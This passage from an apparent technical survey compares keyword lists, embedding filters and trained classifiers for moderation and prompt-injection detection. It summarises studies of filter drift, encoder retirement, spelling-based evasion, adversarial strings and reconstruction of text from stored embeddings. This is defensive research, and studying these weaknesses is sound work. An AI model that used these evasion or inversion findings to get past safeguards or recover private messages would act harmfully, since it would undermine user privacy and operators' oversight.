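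When a signal passes its limit, they retrain a small part of the model on selected recent comments. Most are toxic comments the model is likely to miss, but a quarter are harmless ones it is likely to flag. Including the harmless comments keeps the model from flagging more of everything. For a classifier trained on older news-site comments, this retraining raised recall on later comments from 84.5% to 87.8%.

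Recall can fall much more when the source of the text changes than when time passes. Tuzhykov had two families of language models, Claude and Gemini, write most of the SITO messages, and added 54 from a third family, Qwen. Recall was 93.6% on Claude's messages, 89.5% on Gemini's and 67.9% on Qwen's. The Qwen figure is based on only 28 harmful messages and has a confidence interval of 49% to 82%, but even the top of that range is below the recall for Claude and Gemini. Recall on text written by people is unknown.

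### When a vendor replaces the encoder

A filter can also stop working when the messages haven't changed at all. Each encoder has its own coordinate system, and training doesn't determine which position in the vector will represent what. Suppose a new encoder is just as good as the old one but returns the first two numbers in the opposite order. All similarities between its vectors are the same as before, so a reference bank works once the operator recomputes it. The old classifier head does not:

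| Message | Old embedding | Probability of harm | New embedding | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kill the man next door | (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) | 0.53 | (0.9, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.37 |
| kill the process on port 8080 | (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.39 | (0.2, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.50 |

The head now scores the harmless message as more dangerous than the threat, without raising an error. If the new vectors have a different number of dimensions, the head can't run at all, so the failure is easy to notice.

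Vendors retire encoders. In *Older Embedding models will be discontinued on Oct 30, 2025*, the user intrafusion quotes an email from Google announcing that four embedding models would stop working on that date. By February 2026, users in *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API*, a thread on Google's forum, were also reporting errors from text-embedding-004, which had the best results in Broyde and Joshi's medical test. In another thread, *text-multilingual-embedding-002*, the user geco1235 asked whether changing models means embedding a whole text database again and was told that it does.

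Engineers have tried to avoid this by training an adapter, a function that converts new vectors into the old coordinate system. In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) reports that searches with such an adapter kept 95% to 99% of the recall of a full re-embedding. In *When the Bill Falls*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object that upgrading is pointless unless the adapter also beats the old encoder. In one of their tests, the old encoder had 94.7% of the new one's recall, while the best of five types of adapter had 64%. Across all their pairs of encoders, an adapter beat the old encoder in only one case, by a negligible margin. Every method that let them retire the old index eventually required re-encoding every document.

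These studies are about search engines with up to millions of documents. A filter's bank of a few thousand examples takes minutes to recompute, so retraining the head, choosing a new threshold and testing the result take more work.

How much a smaller update would damage a head is less clear. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, added random noise to embeddings and report that a toxicity classifier's AUROC fell from at least 0.85 to about 0.50, although its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. They describe the noise as turning each vector by about 1°. But their formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every entry. With 896 entries, the noise has a length of about

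0.02 × √896 = 0.6

compared with 1 for the embedding itself, which turns the vector by about 31°. They also report a similar collapse when all vectors shift by the same amount in the same direction. That is hard to explain, since such a shift adds nearly the same amount to every score and leaves their order almost unchanged. The study also simulated updates rather than testing a real one. Its advice to check a classifier on labelled examples after every update is still sound, because confidence scores alone may not reveal a failure.

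Vendors could prevent much of this trouble. Janeiro and colleagues trained smaller versions of OmniSONAR to reproduce the full model's vectors, so that a head trained on one size can work with another. An operator who runs an open encoder can also keep the old version as long as needed.

### Deliberate evasion

People trying to evade a filter can often lower its detection rate. One defence is to convert unusual characters and spellings to a standard form before filtering. The operator should convert the labelled examples in the same way, so that the filter compares texts in the same form, and then check that the conversion hasn't damaged text written in dialect or in another alphabet.

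Cleaning text addresses only part of the problem. In *Lost in Moderation*, unusual spelling accounted for at most 3% of the missed hate speech that the researchers examined, while indirect expression accounted for 19% to 28%. Spelling may matter more in practice, because nobody wrote those texts to get past these particular services. LionGuard 2's typo test, which showed a small loss, has the same limitation.

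Retraining on difficult examples can help a classifier catch text it used to miss. Xin and colleagues tested a classifier on DynaHate, a collection that includes texts people wrote to expose classifiers' mistakes. Recall rose from 71.1% to 85.2% after retraining on selected examples from that collection. People trying to evade the classifier will then look for other text it misses, so operators have to keep collecting and labelling new cases.

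### What stored embeddings reveal

An attacker who obtains stored embeddings can often reconstruct much of the original text, so operators who keep only the embeddings of messages, for retraining or for a reference bank, protect their users less than they may think. In vec2text, the best-known method, one model guesses the text from its embedding. A second model embeds the guess, compares the result with the stolen vector and revises the wording, and the process repeats. The attacker needs access to the same encoder, which anyone can buy if the encoder is commercial.

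*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested this on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with 800 texts in each category. The table shows the share of texts that the attack recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

| Encoder | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |
| Mistral mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
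| GTR-base | 11.1% | 14.8% |

The health-related texts were prompts such as questions about symptoms, not medical records, and their repetitive wording may have made them easier to recover. Longer texts may be harder to recover word for word, but an attacker can extract sensitive information without recovering every word. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) recovered such information from more than 80% of embedded texts from the emails of the energy company Enron, with every encoder tested. Its method doesn't require training a new model for each encoder.

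Altering the vectors offers limited protection. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) notes that adding noise makes reconstruction harder, but that only small amounts leave searches accurate enough to be useful. Multiplying every vector by a secret number s doesn't work either, because an attacker can divide each vector by its length:

s·e / ‖s·e‖ = e / ‖e‖, for any positive s

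Operators need to protect embeddings as carefully as messages, with the same access controls and deletion dates. A filter with a trained head can discard each embedding once it has scored the message. A nearest-neighbour filter has to keep its bank of stored examples, so its operator should avoid filling it with embeddings of users' private messages. An operator that keeps embeddings but deletes the text would also have nothing to re-encode when the vendor retires the encoder.

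## How do embedding filters compare with keyword lists and patterns?

Few published studies test a keyword list and an embedding filter on the same texts. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a direct comparison. On prompts for image generators, a keyword list did slightly better than an embedding filter when the harmful prompts contained the listed words, but far worse when they contained synonyms. Most other studies cover only one kind of filter, or count what filters remove without checking whether it should have been removed.

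### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test runs both filters on the same texts, which were not used to build either one, and applies the same definition of harm to both. It also compares how much harmful text each filter catches at the same false-positive rate, because an operator can adjust an embedding filter's threshold, while a keyword list usually has only one setting.

The invented embedding filter from the first section scored 100 harmful and 900 harmless messages. Suppose a keyword list flags 45 of the harmful messages and 5 of the harmless ones.

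| Filter | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 45% | 0.6% | 0.60 |
| Embedding filter, threshold 0.5 | 80% | 5% | 0.71 |
| Embedding filter, threshold 0.9 | 50% | 0.6% | 0.65 |

With its threshold at 0.5, the embedding filter catches 35 more harmful messages than the keyword list but raises nine times as many false positives. When the threshold is set to match the list's false-positive rate, the filter catches only 5 more.

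AUROC would also exaggerate the gap. A list either flags a message or doesn't, so its AUROC is the average of its recall and the share of harmless messages it allows. The list's AUROC here is 0.72 and the embedding filter's is 0.89, mostly because the embedding filter's threshold can be adjusted and the list has only one setting.

### What a hate-speech list matches

The definition of harm can change a keyword list's measured precision from 5% to about 80%. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, collected tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a public list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. At least three people labelled each tweet in a random sample of about 25,000. Only 5% of the tweets were judged to be hate speech by a majority of their labellers, and 1.3% by all of them.

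Another 76% of the tweets were offensive but not hateful, so the same list would be right about 81% of the time for an operator who wanted to remove all offensive language. The rest were harmless and included ordinary uses of "bird" and "charlie", which are both on the list.

Every tweet in the sample contained a listed term, so the study can't show how much hate speech the list misses. It also doesn't test embeddings. Davidson and colleagues trained logistic regression on words, short word sequences and a few other features of each tweet. For hateful tweets, the classifier's precision was 44% and its recall was 61%. These figures may be higher than they would be on new tweets, because they trained the final version on the whole dataset and then used it to label the same tweets.

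They advise anyone who must use a list to choose a short, precise one, and published a reduced version of Hatebase. Shortening a list lowers recall. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (2021) notes that a narrow list can be precise, but no list can find hate speech that contains none of its terms.

### A word list and an embedding filter on the same prompts

Latent Guard checks prompts against a list of concepts, such as "murder", but compares meanings instead of spellings. The image generator's own frozen text encoder computes vectors for the tokens of the prompt and of each concept. A small trained layer then applies attention, with queries from the concept and keys and values from the prompt. This gives the prompt a different embedding for each concept, with the most weight on the words related to that concept. The filter blocks the prompt if the cosine similarity between any concept's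 embedding and the corresponding prompt embedding passes a threshold.

Liu and colleagues trained the layer contrastively. For the anchor "murder", the positive might be "a man gets murdered" and one of the negatives a harmless rewrite, "a man gets kissed". Without these rewrites, AUROC on synonyms of the training concepts fell from 0.914 to 0.607. An operator can add or remove concepts without retraining the layer, as with a word list.

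For the main test, a language model wrote prompts about 723 harmful concepts. The team trained on 578 of them and kept 145 for testing. Each test set had equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. The harmful ones came in three versions, which contained the concept's own word, a synonym, or an adversarial string that a search program had chosen to have nearly the same effect on the encoder. These are the accuracies for the 145 unseen concepts:

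| Filter | Listed word | Synonym | Adversarial string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 89.5% | 48.2% | 49.4% |
| Latent Guard | 86.7% | 82.4% | 81.9% |
| BERT similarity, no added training | 73.9% | 59.4% | 51.2% |
| CLIP similarity, no added training | 67.2% | 57.2% | 53.3% |
| Prompted language model | 74.6% | 75.7% | 86.2% |

The test meets the first two conditions of a fair comparison but not the third. The team chose each threshold for accuracy and didn't match false-positive rates. Some of the missing information can be worked out, though. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, accuracy a determines the difference between recall r and the false-positive rate f:

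r − f = 2a − 1

For the word list, recall minus the false-positive rate f is 0.79 on listed words and −0.036 on synonyms. Both tests used the same harmless prompts, so f didn't change, and recall must have fallen by about 83 percentage points. On synonyms, the list flagged a smaller share of the harmful prompts than of the harmless ones, so flagging prompts at random would have worked slightly better at the same false-positive rate. This failure therefore doesn't depend on where the team set the other filters' thresholds.

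Latent Guard's lead on listed words is less certain. The accuracies alone only narrow the list's false-positive rate to between about 4% and 21%, and Latent Guard's to between 0% and 27%. If both had the same false-positive rate, the lead of 2.8 percentage points could easily disappear or grow. The list also had an unusual advantage because it contained exactly the 145 concepts that the language model had used to write the prompts, whereas a real operator's list would have gaps.

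The keyword list's false alarms are surprising because the language model had removed the harmful concept from each harmless prompt. Some may have occurred because the list matched its terms even inside longer words. Matching only whole words would avoid those errors.

The adversarial test favours Latent Guard because it uses the same encoder as the generator. The search program looked for strings that this encoder would represent much like the original harmful word, so the filter received similar representations for the altered and original prompts. An attacker trying to get past Latent Guard itself would search for different strings.

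Without additional training, both similarity scores from existing encoders did worse than the word list on listed words and only a little better than guessing on synonyms.

Liu and colleagues also tested two prompt collections from other researchers, this time using the 578 training concepts as the word list. On Unsafe Diffusion, the word list classified 47.2% of prompts correctly and Latent Guard 79.4%. On I2P++, the figures were 48.5% and 70.1%. The team chose a new threshold for each collection, which helped Latent Guard because a word list has no threshold to adjust.

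Latent Guard still depends on a good list of concepts. Its accuracy on Unsafe Diffusion fell from 79.4% with the full list to 60.0% with a random half of the concepts and 54.8% with a tenth. It adds little computation, because the image generator has to encode the prompt anyway. Checking a prompt against all 578 concepts added about a millisecond on a graphics processor.

### Moderating live chat

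A trained system can behave much like a word list. The live-streaming service Twitch says AutoMod, its tool for screening chat, uses machine learning. Twitch has not published the design, so outsiders can't tell whether it uses embeddings. Citing earlier work, Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen describe AutoMod in *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* as a system of keyword blacklists and heuristics.

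For *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), Shukla, Chong and colleagues sent more than 107,000 comments from four research collections to private Twitch streams with AutoMod's discrimination filters at their strictest setting.

| Collection | Hateful comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SBIC (social media posts) | 19% | 9% |
| DynaHate (written to expose classifiers' mistakes) | 41% | 41% |
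| ToxiGen (machine-written hate, mostly without slurs) | 7% | 2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus (tweets with indirect hate) | 6% | 3% |
| All four | 22% | 16% |

On DynaHate, AutoMod did no better than chance. On the two collections of indirect hate, it let almost everything through.

The researchers then tested whether AutoMod was responding to slurs. They took 110 hateful posts without slurs that it had missed and replaced the name of the targeted group with a slur for that group. AutoMod caught all 110. In a separate analysis, about 90% of the hateful comments it had missed contained no swear words.

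AutoMod also flagged harmless statements that used sensitive words, although Twitch's rules allow such words in an empowering or affectionate sense. Shukla and colleagues had a language model write harmless statements, some educational and some empowering, around 20 sensitive phrases. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of them at a medium setting and 98.5% at the strictest. These rates apply only to statements written around sensitive phrases; across the four collections, AutoMod flagged 16% of harmless comments.

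Small changes to the spelling of 50 sensitive phrases, such as added spaces or punctuation, reduced AutoMod's recall from 100% to as little as 4%, depending on the change. It still recognised most altered forms of a few very common slurs.

Some comments disappeared before they reached AutoMod, and most of them contained particular slurs. The researchers suspect that Twitch runs a blocklist first. If so, the list protects some groups much more than others. With AutoMod's filter for race, ethnicity and religion turned off, this first stage accounted for 37.4% of the recall on hate against Black people, but only 6.1% for Jewish people and 8.6% for Muslims.

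To see how much of this hate a different system could catch, the team gave Twitch's guidelines to seven language models and asked them to judge 10,000 comments, half of them hateful. Shukla and colleagues report that the models' recall was between 72% and 86%, while AutoMod's was 24% on the same comments. They chose the models' prompts without matching false-positive rates, but with equal numbers of hateful and harmless comments, the rate can be recovered from recall r and F1:

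f = 2r / F1 − r − 1

AutoMod's F1 was 0.34, so its false-positive rate was f = 0.48/0.34 − 1.24 = 0.17, or 17%. Two of the language models had recalls of 76% and 78%, and the same formula gives them false-positive rates of 19% to 20%. They caught about three times as much hate as AutoMod with a nearly equal false-positive rate. The other five models had higher false-positive rates, up to about 37%.

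None of these models is an embedding filter, but the ToxiGen results suggest that one could have recognised the comments AutoMod missed. The researchers selected as hateful examples only texts that a fine-tuned RoBERTa encoder had scored at 0.8 or higher for toxicity. The encoder therefore recognised all 20,000 examples, while AutoMod flagged 7%. This selection method makes the comparison unfair, but the encoder's scores do show that the hate was recognisable without slurs.

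In their game-chat study, Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen propose a moderation system whose first stage is a list of profanity patterns, but their experiments don't include that stage. The list would take less than a millisecond per message and remove 5% to 10% of the most blatant abuse. Its precision and recall are unknown, so the study doesn't provide the missing comparison with embedding filters.

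Three kinds of learned filter were tested on chat from the game Dota 2. A linear classifier on frozen Sentence-BERT embeddings had a precision of 93.8% and a recall of 61.2%. A fine-tuned DistilBERT reached 95.4% and 91.8%. GPT-4, prompted without examples and tested on only 100 messages, reached 82.9% and 90.6%. The gap between the first two doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the linear classifier was trained on Wikipedia comments, while DistilBERT was trained on game chat from the same collection as its test messages.

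The paper estimates a cost per million messages of $0.50 for the linear classifier, $5 for DistilBERT and about $1,400 for GPT-4. The linear classifier, the cheapest of the three, took 35 milliseconds per message, at least 35 times the paper's estimate for a pattern list.

### What filters remove from training data

Developers who clean training data face a different trade-off from chat moderators, because no user complains when a filter deletes a harmless web page. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied seven such filters to five samples of English web pages, each with about 103,000 documents, and counted how many mentions of named people each filter would delete. They sorted the people by gender and by whether they came from Western or post-colonial backgrounds.

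| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene-word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Reduced Hatebase list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| fastText classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |
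| Similarity to popular web pages | 33.1% | 44.6% | 33.4% | 42.6% |

The obscene-word list used for the C4 web collection removed about 930 mentions of Western women from an average sample, more than four times the roughly 200 that the fastText classifier removed. But the two word lists differ from each other by even more, so the size of the loss depends more on which list is used than on whether one is used.

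Two of the three classifiers were more skewed against Western women than the obscene-word list was. The list removed mentions of Western women 1.8 times as often as mentions of Western men, compared with 3 times for fastText and about 4 times for profanity-check. The list deleted more text overall than the classifiers did.

Part of this imbalance reflects the subject of the pages. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed. A developer may want to remove such pages, but doing so also reduces how often women appear in the training data.

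The words that triggered the deletions show why rules need to be checked on real text. The obscene-word list most often matched "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude", and some of the matches for "dick" were probably the name. The Hatebase list most often matched "slave", "married to", "blacks", "dykes" and "of white". Davidson and colleagues had already reduced this list to make it more precise, but a sentence about a wedding could still trigger it.

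The classifiers also differed in what they removed. Perspective flagged 459 sentences, and profanity-check flagged 90% of them. But profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the 2,649 sentences that fastText flagged. The study had no human labels, so it measures removal and overlap but not accuracy.

The two similarity filters screen for quality rather than harm, and they are a poor substitute for a harm filter. Both were more likely to keep a sentence that the other filters had flagged as harmful than an average sentence. The Wikipedia version kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of the flagged ones, while the other version kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones.

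### A word list followed by a trained classifier

A developer can also use both kinds of filter in sequence. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) aimed to train a language model that knows little about biological weapons. Their filter uses a list of 6,178 technical terms, followed by a fine-tuned ModernBERT, an encoder that can read up to 8,192 tokens at once.

A language model extracted the terms from 15,231 scientific papers on sensitive topics. The team kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in a collection that also included general biology. A document goes to the second stage if it contains two or more listed terms. The encoder then scores it in chunks, and the filter removes the document if any chunk scores above 0.0105, so even a small estimated probability of danger is enough for removal.

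The first stage flagged 8.42% of the 410 million documents in the main training set. It flagged 9.36% of the documents in a smaller set, which was used in the final phase of training and contained more scientific text. The encoder cleared almost half of the documents flagged in the smaller set, so the filter removed 4.96% of that set.

On labelled test documents, the list had 98% recall and 58% precision. These figures imply that it flagged just over half of the harmless documents, many of which were general biology papers. It flags a far smaller share of ordinary web pages, since most contain no virology terms.

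When the team added web documents to the test, precision fell to 44%. The list had already flagged all of these documents, so every harmless one counted as a false alarm. The drop is therefore weak evidence of how well the list works.

The 98% recall is also less reassuring than it looks. The test papers came from the same source as the papers that supplied the terms, and many other test documents were rewritten versions of such papers. The dangerous web pages in the test all came from pages the list had already flagged, so a page that described the same methods without technical terms would not have been included. In use, such a page would never reach the encoder.

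O'Brien and colleagues compared filters by their effect on trained models, using 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on differently filtered data. The first score below is the average of two tests of knowledge related to biological weapons, where lower is better. The second is the average of four tests of general ability.

| Filter in main training | Filter in final phase | Weapons-related knowledge | General ability |
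|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| list only | list only | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| list only | list, then encoder | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| list, then encoder | list, then encoder | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| list, then encoder | list only | 31.0% | 56.2% |

The keyword list alone achieved nearly all of the reduction in dangerous knowledge. Adding the encoder kept more harmless scientific text, and general ability scores were up to about two points higher. That gain is uncertain because the best model also scored higher than the one trained on unfiltered data, which removing documents can't easily explain. In that model's final training phase, the team replaced the removed documents with others that the encoder had cleared, so extra scientific text may have helped. Differences this small could also be due to chance.

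The whole filter used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. About half of that went to generating synthetic training documents for the encoder. Running the encoder took about 0.25% of the model's training computation, and would have taken almost 3% if it had run on every document instead of only the flagged ones, assuming flagged and unflagged documents are about equally long. The list therefore saved a good deal of computation, but running the encoder on every document would still have been practical for a developer who distrusted the list's recall.

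The experiment compares a list with a list plus an encoder. It doesn't test the encoder alone, so it can't show which kind of filter is better.

### The case for rules

Rules work best when the harmful thing is a particular string or file rather than a meaning. If someone posts a streamer's home address in the chat, a moderator can add it to a blocklist, which will block later messages that contain it. An embedding filter might score that address much the same as any other.

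The effect of such an edit is also predictable, because the new rule blocks only the messages that match it. Before turning the rule on, an operator can search last month's messages to see exactly which ones it would have blocked. That search would have immediately revealed the problem with "married to". Adding an example to a nearest-neighbour filter, by contrast, shifts the scores of all messages close to that example.

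A rule also gives an exact reason for each decision. The operator can show the user the word that matched, and the user can argue that it was harmless in context. A classifier's score of 0.87 doesn't give the user a specific reason to dispute. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* considers such reasons important in the European Union, where hate speech may lead to punishment and people need a way to contest errors.

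A rule's precision can be close to perfect when the string it matches has only one plausible meaning. A set of 75 patterns, discussed in the next section, had 99.2% precision but only 14.1% recall. Rules work especially well on formats with built-in checks. The last digit of a payment card number depends on the others, so a rule that verifies it rejects nine out of ten random numbers of the right length.

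Fingerprints of known files go further. A standard cryptographic fingerprint has 256 bits, so two different files share one by accident with a probability of about 1 in 10⁷⁷. If a service compared a trillion uploads with ten million stored fingerprints, the expected number of accidental matches would be

10¹² × 10⁷ / 10⁷⁷ = 10⁻⁵⁸

False matches from exact fingerprints come from people adding the wrong file to the bank. The method's weakness is that it misses altered copies, because changing a single pixel produces a completely different fingerprint. Services can instead use fingerprints that tolerate small edits, but these produce some false matches. According to Shukla and colleagues, Discord uses image fingerprints together with machine learning to find child sexual abuse material, and keywords to moderate text.

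Rules can also repair an embedding filter's blind spots, as the hand-written Base64 decoder did for Reflex-Guard.

Keyword lists and patterns lose these advantages when people can express a harm in many ways. Adding words to a list catches more harmful text only when operators correctly guess what people will write, and each ambiguous word adds false alarms. An operator can reasonably use rules for exact strings and known files, and a learned filter for the rest.

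### How fair each test was

| Study | Task | Detectors | Result | Fairness of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Hate speech in tweets | Hatebase list; classifier on word sequences | Precision 5% for the list and 44% for the classifier | Same tweets and definition, but no embeddings, no measure of what the list missed, and unequal false-positive rates |
| Liu and colleagues | Harmful image prompts | Word list; Latent Guard | Accuracy 89.5% and 86.7% on listed words, 48.2% and 82.4% on synonyms | Best available: same prompts and definition, but unequal false-positive rates and an unusually complete list |
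| Shukla and colleagues | Hate in live chat | AutoMod; seven prompted language models | Recall 24% for AutoMod and 72–86% for the models | Same comments, and similar false-positive rates for two models, but no separate word list and no known embedding filter |
| Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen | Toxic game chat | Frozen embeddings; fine-tuned encoder; prompted language models | F1 0.741 for the best frozen design, 0.936 for the best fine-tuned encoder and 0.866 for GPT-4 | No test of keywords, and different training data for the two embedding designs |
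| Stranisci and Hardmeier | Harmful text in training data | Two word lists; three classifiers; two quality filters | The obscene-word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women, fastText 0.9% | Same web pages, but no human labels and so no accuracy |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Weapons-related biology in training data | Word list; word list followed by a fine-tuned encoder | Dangerous knowledge 29.9% with the list alone and 30.5% with the encoder added throughout | Same source data and tests, but no version with the encoder alone |

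## Does the gain come from embeddings or from training on labelled data?

Replacing a keyword list with an embedding classifier changes two things. The filter works with embeddings instead of words, and it is trained on labelled examples instead of relying on someone's guesses about which words signal harm. Either change could explain why the new filter catches more harmful content.

| | No training on labels | Training on labels |
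|---|---|---|
| Words or characters | keyword list | word or character classifier |
| Embeddings | similarity to a fixed concept | embedding classifier |

Most comparisons set a keyword list against an embedding classifier and leave out the trained word or character classifier. Including it splits the gain into two parts:

embedding classifier − keyword list = (word classifier − keyword list) + (embedding classifier − word classifier)

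The first bracket measures what labelled data adds, and the second measures what embeddings add on top of it. Similarity scores from existing encoders did poorly in the Latent Guard test, so embeddings seem to add little on their own.

### A classifier that works on characters

A character n-gram is a run of n neighbouring characters. With an underscore marking the space at each end, the word "open" contains nine runs of three to five characters:

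_op, ope, pen, en_, _ope, open, pen_, _open, open_

If someone writes "0pen" with a zero, three of the nine character n-grams in "open" remain (pen, en_ and pen_). A classifier based on whole words would have no weight for "0pen" unless that spelling occurred in its training data.

The character classifier has a learned weight for each run and adds up the weights of those that occur in the text:

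z = b + Σ w_g, over all runs g in the text

A linear support vector machine flags the text if z is above 0. Training looks for small weights that also keep this loss low, where y is 1 for an attack and −1 for a harmless text:

loss = max(0, 1 − y·z)

Suppose b is −0.1, the run "open" has a weight of −0.5, "pen" has a weight of −0.3 and the other seven runs have weights of 0. The score is −0.9, so the filter allows the text. The loss is 0.1 because the score is 0.1 short of −1, the edge of the margin.

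This classifier computes the same kind of weighted sum as logistic regression on a frozen embedding, but its inputs record only whether a run of characters occurs. It learns to separate attacks from harmless text entirely from its labelled examples, whereas a classifier built on an embedding also uses what the encoder learned from large amounts of other text.

### The Mirror study

*The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) tested how well a character classifier can detect prompt injection. The project began with a question raised by Ayub and Majumdar, whose plots of prompt embeddings showed no clear boundary between harmless and malicious prompts. The flattest of those plots kept only about a quarter of the variation in the embeddings, so the full vectors could still have contained a boundary.

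"Mirror" refers to how Corll arranged the training data. Eight kinds of attack in four languages (English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic) give 32 groups. Each group pairs attacks with harmless texts of similar format, topic and length, so a classifier can't succeed by learning, for example, that long texts are usually attacks. Corll filled 31 of the 32 groups with 5,000 examples from public collections and trained a linear support vector machine on runs of three to five characters.

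The test set had 248 attacks and 276 harmless texts. Corll compared the classifier with 75 hand-written patterns and with Prompt Guard 2, a small neural classifier that Meta trained to detect prompt injections and jailbreaks.

| Filter | Trained on the 5,000 examples | Precision | Recall | Harmless texts flagged | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written patterns | no | 99.2% | 14.1% | not given | under 1 ms |
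| Character classifier | yes | 88.5% | 96.0% | 31 | 0.13 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22 million parameters) | no | 88.7% | 44.4% | 14 | 49 ms |

The precision and recall reported for the patterns can't both come from these 524 texts. A recall of 14.1% would mean the patterns caught 35 attacks, so their precision would be 100% with no false alarms or 97.2% with one. Both figures may come from a larger test set. The patterns would still have missed most attacks, so training on labelled data produced a very large gain in recall without any embeddings.

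The comparison with Prompt Guard 2 is harder to interpret. Precision is almost equal, but the character classifier caught 2.2 times as many attacks and flagged 2.2 times as many harmless texts (11.2% against 5.1%). To match it at a lower threshold, Prompt Guard 2 would have to catch 128 more attacks with 17 more false alarms, but Corll did not test it at other thresholds. A version with 86 million parameters had nearly the same recall, so a somewhat larger model of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

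The bigger problem is that Corll trained only the character classifier on the 5,000 matched examples, which cover the same languages and kinds of attack as the test set. An encoder fine-tuned on those examples might have beaten both systems, so the study can't show that characters work better than embeddings.

Corll's work offers some evidence that the arrangement of the training data matters. An earlier version of the project kept the type of classifier fixed and varied the share of training data that came from matched groups. Average F1 was 0.837 with only matched data, 0.819 with half and 0.788 with none. A later version with cleaner data reached 0.926, but on a different test set, so the improvement can't be attributed to the training data alone.

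The character classifier wrongly flagged 51.9% of 2,386 harmless documents about security, while Prompt Guard 2 flagged 21.3%. Such documents often quote attacks, and a quoted attack contains the same characters as a real one. Raising the character classifier's threshold cut its false alarms to 12.3%, but Corll does not report recall at that threshold, so the classifier may have stopped catching many real attacks.

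### PromptScreen

A word classifier in the PromptScreen filtering pipeline produced an even wider gap. In *Efficient Jailbreak Mitigation Using Semantic Linear Classification in a Multi-Staged Pipeline*, Rao, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a linear support vector machine on more than 28,000 prompts and tested it on more than 2,000 others. They reduced words to their dictionary forms and weighted them by TF-IDF, which gives a word less weight the more texts it appears in. They call the classifier "semantic", although its inputs are weighted word counts.

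The word classifier labelled 93.4% of the test prompts correctly, compared with 35.1% for ShieldGemma, a language model built for moderation. Rao and colleagues treat "harmless" as the positive class. Converted to block rates, their figures are 96.5% of attacks and 13.0% of harmless prompts for the word classifier, and 4.6% and 2.3% for ShieldGemma.

These figures imply that about two thirds of the test prompts were attacks. A filter that blocked every prompt would therefore have had an accuracy of about 67%, almost twice ShieldGemma's. ShieldGemma scored low mainly because it was not trained for this task. It checks text against guidelines on harmful content, while many of these attacks only try to override an application's instructions. As in the Mirror study, only the word classifier was trained on data from the collection used in the test.

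### Words and embeddings trained on the same labels

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) ran the missing control by training logistic regression twice on the same 694 prompts, once with TF-IDF-weighted single words and word pairs and once with frozen BGE-small embeddings. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa on these prompts. The table shows AUROC, averaged over three random selections of the training data.

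| Test set | Words | Frozen embeddings | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 0.896 | 0.933 | 0.982 |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions from new sources | 0.673 | 0.828 | 0.868 |
| Prompt injections and harmless prompts from a new source | 0.743 | 0.803 | 0.840 |
| Prompt injections and harmless prompts with attack-like words | 0.923 | 0.647 | 0.834 |

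The frozen embeddings did better on three of the four tests. The labels and the type of classifier were the same, so this gain must come from the representation. The gain was largest for harmful requests from new sources. With only 694 training prompts, many words in those requests would have been rare or missing in training, but the encoder could still place them near familiar ones.

On the test with attack-like words, the word classifier won by a wide margin. All the harmless prompts in that test came from NotInject, and all the attacks from another collection. Akinrele and Gowda attribute the result to regular wording in the data that simple word counts can pick up. If so, the word classifier may have benefited more from differences in wording between the two sources than from an ability to recognise attacks.

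Adding hand-written rules that look for phrases typical of attacks, such as references to system prompts, lowered the word classifier's AUROC on this test from 0.923 to 0.778. The same rules raised its AUROC on harmful requests from 0.673 to 0.739.

Even where embeddings did better, neither classifier would have made a good filter by itself. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the classifier using frozen embeddings caught 41% of the harmful requests from new sources and 24% of the injections from a new source. The word classifier caught 28% and 15%.

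The difference between words and embeddings shrinks when there is far more labelled data and the sources are familiar. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained logistic regression on words and fine-tuned two encoders, all on the same 27,093 prompts. They also tested a small set of hand-written patterns. The last column shows how many of 1,472 harmless prompts about security and similar subjects each filter flagged.

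| Filter | F1 on the ordinary test set | Harmless security-related prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written patterns | 0.067 | 22.9% |
| Word classifier | 0.966 | 40.9% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 47.0% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 38.3% |

These results allow the gain from patterns to DeBERTa to be split as described at the start of this section:

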